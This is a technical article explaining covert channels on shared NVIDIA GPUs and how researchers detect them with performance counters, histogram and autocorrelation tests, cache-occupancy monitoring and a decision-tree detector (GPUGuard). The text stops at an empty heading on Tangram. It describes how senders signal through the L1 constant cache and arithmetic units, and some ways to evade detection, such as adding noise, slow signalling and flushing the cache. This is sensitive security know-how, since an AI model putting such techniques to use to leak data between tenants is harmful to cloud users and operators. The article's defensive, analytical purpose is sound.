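# Detecting Covert Channels on Shared GPUs with Performance Counters and Anomaly Detection

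## What is a GPU covert channel, and what traces does it leave?

A covert channel is a hidden path by which two colluding programs pass information that their machine's security policy forbids them to exchange. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a highly parallel chip, now the main platform for large-scale machine learning. Programs that share a GPU also share its caches, arithmetic units and memory, which gives them many such paths. The sender keeps some part of the chip busy or leaves it idle, and the receiver measures how fast its own work runs on the same part. Researchers have built these channels on NVIDIA GPUs since at least 2017. It is less clear whether the operator of a shared GPU can detect them. That depends largely on what usage data the hardware records.

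In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent a program from passing on the data it handles, and used the word "covert" for channels that were not meant to carry information at all. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The current *covert channel* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term more narrowly, as a channel that two cooperating parties use to break the security policy without exceeding their access rights. Covert channels are hard to detect because the sender reads only data it may read and the receiver runs only code it may run, so no access check fails.

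A side channel is an unintended leak from a victim that does not cooperate. NIST's *side channel* entry gives execution time and power consumption as examples of what an attacker might observe. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, recovered a complete 128-bit encryption key by timing a GPU program while it encrypted. The literature does not always distinguish side channels from covert channels. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, treat covert channels as a subtype of side channel and, like many others, call the sender a trojan and the receiver a spy. The distinction matters for detection because a side-channel victim does its ordinary work, while whoever writes a covert-channel sender decides how fast it signals, how heavily it loads the hardware and when it pauses. A detector that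 catches side-channel attacks may therefore do worse against deliberate signalling.

### How programs share a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU has tens to over a hundred streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the computing. A program launched on the GPU, called a kernel, runs as many threads at once. The threads are grouped into blocks. Each block runs on a single SM, which handles its threads in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the manual for its kernel-measurement tool, each SM has four partitions. Each partition has its own warp scheduler, which picks the warp that issues the next instruction, and its own execution units, including special function units for operations such as sines. The four partitions share a small, fast first-level (L1) cache. All the SMs share a larger second-level (L2) cache, through which they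 access the GPU's main memory.

An SM can hold blocks from different kernels at the same time, so two programs on the same SM may compete for a warp scheduler or only for the L1 cache. Programs on different SMs can compete only for the L2 cache and memory. Contention is the delay one program suffers because another is using the same resource.

How much hardware two programs share at once depends on how the operator divides the GPU. Under time slicing, which NVIDIA's *Architecture* page describes, programs take turns on the whole GPU, so kernels from separate programs do not run at the same time. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets them run at the same time. Each program keeps its own memory addresses, but according to NVIDIA's *Concepts* page, MPS programs share caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. By default, MPS serves only one Linux user at a time, though an administrator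 can lift this restriction. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) physically divides the chip into up to seven instances. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, each instance has its own path through the memory system, including its own portion of the L2 cache. MIG removes much of the shared hardware but not all of it. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a covert channel through a set of access counters that MIG instances still share.

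### Sending one bit

*Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Khasawneh and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2017) presented a first study of covert-channel attacks on GPUs used for general computing. The study used three NVIDIA cards from successive hardware generations: a Tesla C2075 (Fermi), a Tesla K40C (Kepler) and a Quadro M4000 (Maxwell). A year later, *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) listed no other work on covert channels.

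Their simplest channel on the Kepler card used the L1 constant cache, which holds two kilobytes of read-only values. The cache has eight sets of four 64-byte lines, and the address of a piece of data determines its set. Addresses 512 bytes apart fall into the same set, so a program that steps through a two-kilobyte array in strides of 512 bytes touches four lines and fills one set. The receiver first fills a set this way. To send a 1, the sender then reads four lines of its own that belong in the same set, which pushes the receiver's lines out. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then reads its lines again and times the access. If the lines are still in the cache, this takes about 49 clock cycles and the receiver records a 0; if the GPU has to fetch them again, it takes about 112 cycles and the receiver records a 1.

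Arithmetic units work just as well. In the channel over the special function units, the receiver continuously computes sines and times them, while the sender computes sines only to send a 1. On the Kepler card, each operation took 18 cycles without the sender and 24 with it. The slowdown appeared mostly between warps on the same scheduler, so the two programs had to choose their warp counts carefully. Main memory was harder to use because its bandwidth is so large that ordinary reads and writes produced no reliable contention. The team instead used atomic operations, which update a memory location in one indivisible step and rely on a limited number of hardware units.

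These first versions were slow. The cache version launched a new pair of kernels for every bit and repeated each L1 access about 20 times to ensure that sender and receiver overlapped. The faster cache version launches each kernel once and synchronizes the two with a handshake, using one cache set for a "ready to send" signal and another for a "ready to receive" signal. The six remaining sets each carry a bit in parallel, and every SM runs its own copy of the channel. The faster special function unit version uses all warp schedulers and all SMs at once.

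| Card | L1 constant cache, first version | L1 constant cache, fastest | Special function units, first version | Special function units, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla C2075 (Fermi) | 33 kb/s | 2.8 Mb/s | 21 kb/s | 380 kb/s |
| Tesla K40C (Kepler) | 42 kb/s | 4.25 Mb/s | 24 kb/s | 1.2 Mb/s |
| Quadro M4000 (Maxwell) | 42 kb/s | 3.7 Mb/s | 28 kb/s | 1.3 Mb/s |

The study's headline figure, more than 4 megabits per second without errors, thus comes from one channel on one card. The conditions were also favourable. Sender and receiver ran as two streams, which are queues of work inside a single process, rather than as the programs of two separate customers. The receiver could also reserve all 48 kilobytes of an SM's shared memory (a scratch area for the threads of a block) while the sender reserved none, which forced any other kernel that needed shared memory to wait. With this reservation,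 the messages arrived intact even while a suite of benchmark programs ran alongside.

Han and Talbot later removed the first of these reservations by sending data between separate processes under MPS. They used contention inside the unit that loads data from the L1 cache, and reached 20.0 megabits per second on a V100 and 44.0 on the newer H100.

### What a watcher might see

The Kepler cache channel shows how signalling affects the hardware. The receiver's four lines exactly fill one cache set, so after the first pass every read should hit the cache. If the reads keep missing, something else is evicting those lines. An operator who knew how little data the receiver touches could conclude that it has more cache conflicts than its own work explains. In the channel over the special function units, the excess contention would appear as slow arithmetic without an unusual number of cache misses,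 so monitoring only the caches would not detect it.

The conflicts also follow a schedule. At 42 kilobits per second, each bit lasts about 24 microseconds, during which the sender either causes conflicts in the cache set or leaves it alone. The message need not be regular, and a long run of zeros causes no conflicts in that set. But the handshake in the faster version uses two additional sets for every bit, whether 0 or 1. Synchronisation therefore makes the channel faster and more robust but adds regular cache activity that does not depend on the message.

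Finally, the activity of the two programs is correlated. The receiver slows down when the sender becomes active and recovers when the sender stops, and this repeats thousands of times. The correlation can't be eliminated entirely, because the receiver reads the message from the sender's effect on its timing.

None of these signs proves that a covert channel exists, because ordinary programs on the same SM also evict each other's data and slow each other down. Many also produce alternating patterns. Fast matrix multiplication, the core of most machine learning, processes its data tile by tile, so it should load the memory units in regular bursts. Naghibijouybari and colleagues suggested detecting anomalous contention as a possible defence, but thought it needed a detailed evaluation first, given how much contention GPU work is likely to produce naturally.

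### What a performance counter records

Operators usually look for these traces with performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events. NVIDIA's *CUDA Profiler Users Guide* defines an event as a countable activity or occurrence on the device, such as an executed instruction or a cache miss. Software reads the registers after a kernel finishes or at fixed intervals while it runs. A chip usually has many copies of each unit, and NVIDIA's tool reports the sum, average, minimum and maximum across all of them.

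A total like this discards most of what would identify a covert channel. Suppose the first version of the Kepler cache channel runs for one millisecond and half the bits are 1s. It sends about 21 ones, each with some 20 repetitions, and in each repetition the receiver and the sender each incur up to four misses, which adds up to roughly 3,400 misses on an SM. A harmless kernel that reads a full 64-kilobyte table of constants a little over three times produces about the same number. The total doesn't show that the channel's misses arrive in 24-microsecond bursts and all fall in one cache set.

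Sampling the counters over time recovers some of the timing. On many recent NVIDIA GPUs, the tool can read counters as often as once per microsecond, which is fast enough to resolve bits of this length. However, the hardware can count only a limited number of events at once, so the operator has to decide in advance which units to watch.

A cache miss counter goes up when a line is absent, but it doesn't record which program evicted the line, so the total can't establish which program delayed another. This problem is greatest in the parts that the whole chip shares. NVIDIA warns that other engines on the GPU, such as those that copy data or decode video, also use the L2 cache and main memory, and that the SMs' memory traffic can't be isolated from theirs. It recommends profiling without other processes on the GPU. By default, its profiling tool also runs kernels one after another, partly so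 that it can assign each measurement to the right kernel. This gives clean figures for tuning a program, but it removes the overlap in which contention happens, and so also removes the covert channel.

An operator can subdivide a MIG instance into parts that have their own SMs but share memory. According to NVIDIA's *Special Configurations* page, CUPTI, the programming interface for the counters, returns no valid data for hardware units that these parts share. Even on an undivided GPU, the drivers by default let only privileged users read the counters.

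### Three kinds of detection

Proposals for detecting covert channels differ mainly in what they compare the measurements with. One approach looks for the known pattern of an attack. Against the Kepler channel, such a detector would search for two programs that repeatedly evict each other's data from the same cache set at a steady interval. This approach requires no knowledge of what the tenants (the customers whose programs run on the machine) normally do, and an alarm identifies the unit, the rhythm and the two programs involved. But someone must have described the pattern beforehand, and the detector must monitor the right unit, so a rule written for cache evictions won't detect a channel that uses sine calculations.

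Anomaly detection instead starts with the counters of ordinary workloads. The operator records them, builds a statistical model, and flags whatever departs from it. In principle this can expose a channel that nobody has described, provided that the channel noticeably changes at least one of the recorded counters. The weakness is that it can also flag harmless changes, such as a customer installing a new model or changing the batch size.

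Besides hardware events, an operator can review scheduling records. These list which programs were co-resident, meaning that they occupied the same GPU at the same time or in alternating turns, and may also show how often the programs launched kernels and what resources they requested. The first version of the 2017 channel would be easy to notice in these records because it launches two kernels per bit, which at 42 kilobits per second is more than 80,000 launches a second. The synchronised version launches two kernels once and then signals for as long as they run, so the records would show only that they overlapped, and perhaps an unusual request for all the shared memory of an SM. Overlap proves only that the programs had an opportunity to communicate. But scheduling records name the programs, which counter totals do not, so an operator who has both can check whether the contention appears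 only when the same two programs are running together.

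## How can signalling be recognised from patterns of contention?

A counter total doesn't show when conflicts happened or which programs caused them, and a covert channel detector needs both. Chen and Venkataramani (2014), in *CC-Hunter*, built a detector that uses this information. They designed it for CPUs and tested it only there, but their paper remains the clearest statement of the method. They start from the premise that the sender must create conflicts that the receiver can measure, and keep creating them for as long as the message lasts. A detector can therefore look for recurring conflicts without knowing what code the pair has agreed on. The receiver also leaves traces because, as *Understanding Contention-Based Channels* points out, it can read a bit only by using the shared resource, whereas an eavesdropper on a network can listen without sending anything.

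The pattern of conflicts depends on the hardware. Conflicts on a bus or an arithmetic unit come in bursts separated by quiet periods. In a cache, the two programs take turns evicting each other's data. CC-Hunter has a separate test for each pattern.

### Bursts on a bus or an arithmetic unit

The first step is to choose an event that occurs only when programs interfere with each other. For the memory bus, Chen and Venkataramani chose the bus lock. On common Intel and AMD processors, an indivisible memory access that straddles two cache lines locks the bus and delays other programs. The sender repeats such accesses to send a 1 and leaves the bus unlocked to send a 0. For the integer divider, the event is a division instruction that waits because another program's division occupies the unit. Counting all divisions would only measure how much arithmetic the programs do.

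The times at which the event occurs form a time series called the event train, in which a 1 appears as a dense band of events and a 0 as a gap. The detector divides the train into equal intervals and counts the events in each. The interval length is a constant divided by the average event rate, and the constant depends on the slowest and fastest signalling that the hardware unit can carry. The interval was 100,000 clock cycles (40 microseconds on the 2.5-gigahertz processor used) for the memory bus and 500 cycles (200 nanoseconds) for the divider.

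Bursts disappear from the data if the intervals are too short or too long. When they are too short, nearly all of them contain one event or none, and the counts resemble the Poisson distribution that independent events at a steady average rate would produce. When they are too long, each one averages over several bursts and gaps, and the counts cluster around their mean.

The detector uses the counts to build an event density histogram, which shows how many intervals contained no events, how many contained one, and so on. Ordinary contention falls mostly in the low bins and tails off to the right. A channel adds a second peak at higher counts. In the experiments, this peak was at about 20 events per interval for the bus and between 84 and 105 for the divider. To set a threshold between the two groups, the detector scans from the left for the first bin that is lower than the one before it and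 no higher than the one after it. If there is no such bin, it uses the point where the curve flattens. The bins beyond this threshold form the burst distribution, which has a mean above one event per interval.

Chen and Venkataramani next calculate what they call a likelihood ratio, which is the share of intervals with at least one event that belong to the burst distribution. Ratios above 0.5 go on to further analysis. The name is misleading, because in statistics a likelihood ratio usually compares how well two hypotheses explain the data.

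Two invented histograms show how this works. Each covers a tenth of a second, cut into 2,500 intervals of 40 microseconds.

| Bus locks in the interval | Pair A: number of intervals | Pair B: number of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 7 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 9 to 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 to 21 | 90 | 0 |

For pair A, the threshold is three bus locks. Of the 100 intervals with any events, 90 lie beyond it, so the ratio is 0.9 and the pair is suspicious. For pair B, the threshold is four and only 20 of the 100 intervals lie beyond it, so the ratio is 0.2. Both pairs have bursts, but in pair B they are a minor part of the contention.

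Leaving out the empty intervals makes the ratio less sensitive to how often the sender signals, which helps detect slow channels. But this works only if few other events occur on the unit. If the sender in pair A slows to a tenth of its rate, leaving 9 burst intervals and the same 10 ordinary ones, the ratio drops to 9/19, or 0.47, and the test misses the channel. With only one ordinary interval, the ratio would still be 0.9. The test therefore suits events that are rare in normal programs, such as bus locks.

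A program that does something unusual once could also produce a high ratio in one histogram, so the last step checks whether the bursts recur. The detector makes one histogram per time quantum, the tenth of a second that a program can run before the operating system may switch to another, and collects 512 of them over 51.2 seconds. It turns each histogram into a string of symbols and groups similar strings with k-means clustering, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of group averages. If histograms with significant bursts keep appearing, the detector reports a possible channel. The bursts needn't be evenly spaced, so sending at irregular intervals does little to avoid detection.

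### Turn-taking in a cache

The cache channel in these experiments used two groups of cache sets. The sender replaced the contents of one group to send a 1 and the other to send a 0, and the receiver timed both groups to see which had become slow. Since either bit causes evictions, a histogram shows no clear contrast between busy and quiet intervals. But the evictions follow a regular order, in which the sender evicts the receiver's data, then the receiver reloads its data and evicts the sender's.

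CC-Hunter records this order by labelling each conflict with the program that did the evicting and the program that lost its data. If the sender evicts the receiver's data, the entry might be 1, and in the opposite case 0. (The detector doesn't have to know which program is the sender, since each ordered pair of programs gets its own label.) The result is a series of labels $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n$ with mean $\bar{X}$. The detector then calculates how closely the series resembles a copy of itself shifted by $p$ places:

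$$r_p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-p}(X_i-\bar{X})(X_{i+p}-\bar{X})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i-\bar{X})^2}$$

This is the autocorrelation coefficient at lag $p$. It is close to 1 if the shifted series matches the original, close to 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if high values in one line up with low values in the other.

In the short series 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, the two programs take turns evicting two of each other's cache lines. The mean is 0.5, so every entry deviates from it by ±0.5, and the denominator is 8 × 0.25 = 2. At lag 2, each of the six pairs contains a 1 and a 0, so the numerator is 6 × (−0.25) = −1.5 and the coefficient is −0.75. At lag 4, the four remaining pairs all match, so the numerator is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the coefficient is 0.5. This peak shows that the pattern repeats every four conflicts. It is only 0.5 because a shift of four leaves half of the entries in such a short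 series without a partner. With 400 entries in the same pattern, the coefficient at lag 4 would be 0.99.

The lag here is measured in conflicts rather than time, so if the pair pauses between bits and nothing else causes conflicts meanwhile, the series of labels stays the same. The length of the pattern depends on the number of cache sets over which the two programs compete. In the main experiment they competed over 512 sets, and the highest coefficient, 0.893, came at lag 533. At lag 512 it was about 0.85. Chen and Venkataramani attribute the difference to stray conflicts from the surrounding code and from other programs, which add entries to the series and stretch the pattern.

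### How well it worked

These results all come from a simulated quad-core processor running a full Linux system, with at least three other programs active to create interference. Chen and Venkataramani first checked the timing of their channels against a real Intel server. They ran the channels at rates from 0.1 to 1,000 bits per second and, in a separate test, sent 256 random 64-bit messages. The likelihood ratio stayed above 0.9 throughout for the bus and divider channels. The cache channel gave peaks of around 0.95 when they varied the number of sets between 64 and 512.

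The evidence was weak only for the cache channel at 0.1 bits per second, where the autocorrelation was still periodic but had low peaks. A sender this slow causes a brief flurry of conflicts for each bit and then stays silent for a long time, so a full time quantum also contains many unrelated conflicts. Shortening the observation window to three quarters, a half and a quarter of a time quantum restored clear peaks. However, more windows mean more tests and more chances for an innocent program to look periodic, and Chen and Venkataramani report no false-alarm test specifically for the shorter windows.

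To test innocent programs, they ran 128 pairs of standard benchmarks side by side on one core, choosing pairs that were likely to conflict, such as two programs with many bus accesses or two with many divisions. Most showed no bursts or only random ones. A pair of mail servers produced a second hump, between five and eight events per interval, but its likelihood ratio was below 0.5. A pair of web servers was briefly periodic between lags 120 and 180. None of the pairs set off an alarm.

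That is a good result on a demanding selection, but the sample is small. Even if the pairs had been sampled at random, no alarms in 128 pairs would be compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 2 per cent. Chen and Venkataramani also chose the 0.5 threshold after seeing that known channels scored at least 0.9 and ordinary programs less than 0.5, so the threshold wasn't independent of the evidence.

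The range of channel speeds also limits this method. *Understanding Contention-Based Channels* measured capacities of 566 kilobits per second for the memory bus and 217 for the L1 cache on an ordinary Intel desktop processor, several hundred times the fastest rate in the CC-Hunter tests. At 566 kilobits per second, one 40-microsecond interval would hold about 23 bits, and the busy and quiet bits would average out. A shorter interval should fix this, but the operator would then have to guess the channel's speed in advance or run the analysis at several interval lengths.

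Chen and Venkataramani also considered a sender that adds random conflicts to hide its pattern. They argue that this would ruin the message, citing an earlier cache study in which at least 20 per cent of the bits were wrong when 64 users shared the processor. But this applies only if the noise affects the same hardware at the same time as the signal. Their detector also can't catch a leak that succeeds in a single pass, because there is no recurring pattern. A sender may also escape statistical detection by signalling slowly enough.

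### The extra hardware

CC-Hunter needs measurements that ordinary performance counters don't provide. For the divider, the processor would have to count the cycles one program spends waiting for another, which no processor at the time did, according to Chen and Venkataramani. They expected simpler counters to produce many false positives.

Their solution is a small circuit, the CC-auditor. An administrator uses a privileged instruction to select the units to watch, and those units then signal every relevant conflict. The circuit adds up the signals in a register and updates a 128-bin histogram at the end of each interval. Software collects the histogram after every time quantum.

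Caches require more work, because the circuit has to separate conflict misses from other misses. A conflict miss happens when too many pieces of data compete for one cache set while there is still room elsewhere in the cache. To identify these misses approximately, the circuit divides recent accesses into four generations, each covering about a quarter of the cache. When the cache evicts a piece of data, the circuit records its address in a Bloom filter, a compact record that shows whether an item has probably been entered before. If a program requests the same data while the address is still on record, the eviction came too early and the miss counts as a conflict. Seven extra bits per cache line store the generations and the current owner. Three of these bits identify the owner, which is enough for the eight programs that can run at once on four cores with two threads each.

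The team estimates that all this would occupy about 0.008 square millimetres of a 263-square-millimetre chip, draw about 9 milliwatts, and slow cache accesses by about 1.5 per cent. The more serious restriction is that the auditor can watch only two units at a time, to keep the overhead acceptable. The administrator has to choose these units based on what is known about the current jobs.

### From cache misses to cache occupancy

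Operators with existing servers cannot use a detector that needs a new chip. They could instead look for two programs whose ordinary cache-miss counts rise and fall together, but this pattern is easy to disguise. *Towards a Better Indicator for Cache Timing Channels* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a channel over 16 cache sets on a simulated quad-core processor. Without any disguise, the sender's and receiver's misses had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation fell to 0.4 when the receiver made additional accesses to 16 other sets at random times. These sets carried no message, so the added misses could hide the pattern without corrupting the bits. CC-Hunter's labels would separate a program's evictions of its own data from its evictions of another program's data, but a plain miss counter mixes them.

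Instead, the team proposed measuring cache occupancy, the number of cache lines each program holds. A program's occupancy doesn't change when it replaces its own data, but when the sender evicts the receiver's data, the sender gains exactly as many lines as the receiver loses. In the same experiment, the correlation between the two occupancies had a magnitude of nearly 1.0 without the noise, and adding the noise changed it by less than 0.01. The experiment covered only one channel and one kind of noise, but the reason for the difference is convincing.

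Occupancy is also practical to measure, because many Intel server processors can already report it for the last-level cache, which all the cores share, through Cache Monitoring Technology. In *COTSknight*, Yao, Fang and colleagues used it to build a working detector on an Intel Xeon server. The software reads each program's occupancy 1,000 times a second, calculates the change since the previous reading, and multiplies the two changes for every pair of programs. If one program gains 16 lines and the other loses 16, the product is −256, and it is −256 again when the lines go back. If a third program takes five lines from each, the product is +25, but the software sets all positive products to zero. If only one program's occupancy changes, the product is already zero. The remaining negative products show when the two programs took cache space from each other.

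The detector then computes the autocorrelation of this record, averages it over several windows, and applies a Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency in the signal. Regular exchanges of cache space produce one or two sharp peaks. In the experiments, the peaks of attacking pairs were usually well above 100 on the team's scale. Innocent pairs stayed below 5 about 80 per cent of the time and exceeded 50 about 2 per cent of the time. Two memory-intensive benchmarks, GemsFDTD and mcf, took a lot of cache space from each other, but they did so at many different frequencies, and none of their peaks reached 20.

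With the threshold at 50, the detector found every attacking pair, including side channels as well as covert channels, within five windows of 2.5 seconds each. The innocent programs ran in 60 groups of four, and about 6 per cent of the pairs crossed the threshold at some point, or about 22 of 360 if the team compared all six pairs in each group. This is worse than CC-Hunter, which raised no false alarms, but these programs ran from beginning to end on a real machine. Groups with little cache activity never caused an alarm.

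Yao and colleagues could accept this rate because an alarm had mild consequences. The software only gave the two programs separate parts of the cache, which slowed innocent programs by less than 5 per cent and sped some up by as much as 9.2 per cent. The same error rate would be hard to defend if an alarm meant stopping a customer's job. Detection also comes late for a short secret, because a channel at one kilobit per second transmits 12,500 bits in 12.5 seconds, enough for nearly a hundred 128-bit encryption keys.

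A follow-up, *Leveraging Cache Management Hardware for Practical Defense against Cache Timing Channel Attacks*, addressed senders that wait for random periods between bits. Such pauses spread the sharp peak over many frequencies. The method cut out the stretches in which neither program's occupancy changed and joined the remaining pieces, which restored a high peak without causing more false alarms. The attack was a prototype, with the sender and receiver running as two threads of one program to make synchronisation easy.

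In another experiment, the sender and receiver ran in separate virtual machines, alongside one streaming video and one running a memory-caching service. Signalling began after about 188 seconds, and four and a half seconds later the pair's peak reached 126. The software then separated the pair, and its signal dropped to almost nothing for the rest of the hour, while the peaks of all other pairs stayed below 3.

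The follow-up also identifies two gaps in detection. Intel's monitor is precise only to about 20 cache sets, so a pair that uses fewer may go undetected, although its channel would be noisier. A program can also hide its gains by using a special instruction to remove its own data from the cache. The team suggests that operators track or block this instruction. *TPPD* (2022), a cache defence that acts only on suspicious pairs, uses patterns of conflict misses to find them and mentions occupancy as an alternative, so the newer measure hasn't completely replaced the older one.

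*SC-K9*, a later paper by Fang, Doroslovacki and Venkataramani, uses a different quantity called reuse distance, which is the number of events of one type that occur between two repetitions of another. They tested it on Spectre, a family of side-channel attacks that make a processor load secret data while it runs ahead on a wrong prediction. The repeated event was a conflict miss, and the events counted in between were loads made on a wrong prediction. On a simulated quad-core processor, a first filter excluded 97 per cent of the cache sets, and the remaining data separated the attacks from ordinary programs. A covert-channel sender does not need wrong predictions, so an operator would have to define another pair of events to detect it.

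According to George Washington University's description of the related patent, *Reuse-trap* is designed to detect attackers who imitate harmless programs and obscure their mutual evictions. Occupancy detection relies on seeing those evictions, so its inventors seem to have made the change because they concluded that a capable attacker could disguise them.

### What a GPU changes

The basic idea carries over to a GPU, where sender and receiver also have to create repeated conflicts, but the settings do not. Han and Talbot reached their 44 megabits per second on an H100 with one sender and one receiver on each of its 132 SMs, which is about a third of a megabit per second per SM, or one bit every 3 microseconds. An interval of 40 microseconds would merge about 13 bits. Even with a counter reading every microsecond, the operator would get only about three readings per bit. COTSknight's one reading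 per millisecond would be far too slow. Even the first and slowest cache channel on the Kepler card sends 42 bits in that time, and the gains and losses between readings would largely cancel out.

The number of places to watch grows with the number of SMs. If the pair signals on every SM to gain speed, the operator can monitor any one of them. But a pair that accepts a lower speed can use a single SM. An auditor that watched each SM in turn for 51.2 seconds would need almost two hours to cover the chip, and it would still miss the channel if it watched the wrong unit.

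The amount of cache a channel uses also affects how easily it can be recognised. The Kepler cache channel worked without errors using at most eight cache sets on each SM, well below the 20 that Intel's occupancy monitor can resolve.

A detector only has to record which customer each of the thousands of threads on an SM belongs to, and with two customers a single bit is enough. But the threads do create background contention, because most of the warps on an SM usually belong to the same kernel and compete with one another for schedulers, arithmetic units and cache. A counter that doesn't label the owner combines this internal contention with the contention between customers.

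An operator also cannot assume that ordinary GPU programs cause little contention. The memory-bus test works because ordinary CPU programs rarely lock the bus, so almost every interval with events in it comes from the channel. NVIDIA recommends that kernels occupy as many SMs as possible, and many kernels, including matrix multiplication, are likely to work in bursts. A busy SM may have hardly any empty intervals, and harmless kernels could produce a burst distribution of their own. In the invented histogram above, ten ordinary intervals were enough to hide a slow sender. CC-Hunter's threshold of 0.5 is not justified on a GPU until someone has measured how real GPU workloads score.

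The cache test can't run without the labels. NVIDIA's overview of CUPTI lists counters for memory traffic, cache hits and misses, and branches, among others. According to NVIDIA's guide to the interface, some of the instruction-level metrics are totals for the whole GPU, for each SM or for each of its partitions. The profiling tool can also assign its results to a kernel or to a chosen stretch of a program's work. As NVIDIA describes them, none of these counters identifies both the program that caused a conflict and the program affected by it.

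The closest substitute is a sampling feature that picks a running warp at fixed intervals and records which instruction it has reached and why it is waiting. One possible reason is a busy arithmetic unit, which is close to the event that CC-Hunter counts for the divider. But the operator can't tell from the record whose work is keeping the unit busy. The samples also have no time resolution, so they can't form an event train. And the feature covers only one CUDA context (a program's state on the GPU) per GPU at a time. Separate customers have separate contexts, so the operator could sample the suspected sender or receiver, but not both at once.

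Occupancy detection has the same problem, because it requires knowing how many cache lines each customer holds. In NVIDIA's tools, "occupancy" refers instead to the share of an SM's warp slots in use.

Repeating a measurement doesn't help either. When a user requests more metrics than the hardware can count at once, NVIDIA's profiler can run the same kernel several times and collect a few metrics each time. This works for tuning a single program, but a covert channel depends on what another customer's program is doing at that moment, and the profiler can't rerun that program. Detectors designed for GPUs, such as GPUGuard, therefore have to add the missing labels in hardware or rely on evidence that doesn't require them.

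## What has been built to detect covert channels on GPUs?

GPUGuard appears to be the only detector designed specifically for covert channels on GPUs. It is meant for kernels that run at the same time, including kernels on the same SM. In *GPUGuard*, Xu, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2019) combined the detector with a defence called Tangram, which separates two programs when the detector raises an alarm. *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Riverside, describes the aim as sharing as much of the hardware as is safe and isolating programs only when a channel is possible. Two members of the GPUGuard team had built the 2017 channels on the Kepler card.

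CC-Hunter's tests are based on an argument about what any covert channel must do to the hardware. GPUGuard instead uses a decision tree, a classifier that learns from labelled examples. Its designers therefore don't have to describe the attack pattern themselves, but they need recordings of both attacks and ordinary programs to train it.

### How a decision tree judges one window

A decision tree classifies an observation window, the span of time over which the detector adds up events, using a series of yes-or-no tests on the window's measurements. Each result leads either to another test or to a final classification.

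The following example tree is invented, not taken from GPUGuard. It checks for the channel over the L1 constant cache in one-millisecond windows. If an SM had no more than 1,000 misses in that cache during a window, the tree raises no alarm. If it had more, the tree checks whether the SM executed more than 50 arithmetic instructions per miss. A program that did so was probably computing with the data it fetched, so the tree raises no alarm. Otherwise, it raises one.

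| Activity in the window (invented) | Constant-cache misses | Arithmetic instructions per miss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache covert channel | 3,400 | 2 | Alarm |
| Simulation that reads a large table | 3,400 | 400 | No alarm |
| Program that copies a large table | 5,000 | 3 | False alarm |
| Channel over the special function units | 0 | Not needed | Missed |

The cache channel and the simulation have the same number of misses, so only the second test distinguishes them. The copying program is harmless but resembles the channel on both measurements. The tree does not detect the channel over the special function units because neither test measures activity in those units. A third test could detect it, but only if the operator recorded a suitable counter and had examples of that channel for training.

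The questions and their thresholds come from training. The standard approach goes back to a 1986 paper by Quinlan, which Xu and colleagues cite. At each step, it chooses the question that best separates the two labels. It measures how mixed a group of windows is by its entropy,

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of windows that contain a channel. Entropy is 1 bit when half of the windows contain a channel, and 0 when all or none do.

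Suppose the training data contain 40 windows with a channel and 40 without, so the entropy is 1 bit. The question about misses puts all 40 channel windows and 10 innocent ones in the "yes" group, and the other 30 innocent ones in the "no" group. The "yes" group has $p = 0.8$ and an entropy of about 0.72, and the "no" group has an entropy of 0. The average weighted by group size is 50/80 × 0.72, or 0.45, so the question removes 0.55 bits of uncertainty. A question that split both kinds of window in half would remove none. If the arithmetic question then clears 8 of the 10 innocent windows in the "yes" group, the finished tree catches every channel window and wrongly flags 2 of the 40 innocent ones, or 5 per cent.

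These rates would overstate the tree's performance on new data, because its thresholds were fitted to these same windows. Testing it on other windows from the same attack program helps only a little, since they will be similar. A harder test would leave a whole channel out of training, for example by training on cache and memory channels and testing on one that uses arithmetic units.

A decision tree takes little compute to run because each verdict needs only a few comparisons, and an operator can see which measurements caused an alarm. But a tree whose inputs are totals for single windows can't recognise the repeating order of evictions that CC-Hunter looks for, unless someone adds a measurement of that pattern.

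### What GPUGuard achieved

Xu and colleagues report that GPUGuard detected contention in every attack they tested and wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of innocent cases. COTSknight's false positive rate was lower, at 6 per cent of pairs, but the two detectors ran on different hardware and programs, so the figures don't show which is better.

The perfect sensitivity is stronger evidence if the test included many different attacks. A detector that catches 30 out of 30 independent attacks could still have a true detection rate as low as about 90 per cent. Repeated runs of one channel are even weaker evidence, because they are not independent.

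New channels have also appeared since GPUGuard was published in 2019. *Microarchitectural Attacks in Heterogeneous Systems*, a survey (Naghibijouybari, Mohammadian Koruyeh and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2022), lists two from 2021, one through the shared buffer that stores recent address translations and another through the network that connects the SMs. A decision tree trained on earlier channels might still flag them if they affected the same counters, but the 2019 result is not evidence that it would.

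The tests probably ran in a simulator. The GPUGuard paper cites a detailed GPU simulator, a tool for turning circuit descriptions into chip designs, and a design kit for estimating the size and power of such circuits. Researchers use these tools to evaluate hardware that nobody has manufactured. The paper also cites Rodinia and Parboil, GPU benchmark collections from 2009 and 2012, which probably supplied at least some of the innocent workloads. Both are older than today's large language models. Training and serving these models may cause quite different patterns of contention, so the 8.5 per cent rate may not hold for a modern GPU cluster.

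### How Tangram separates programs

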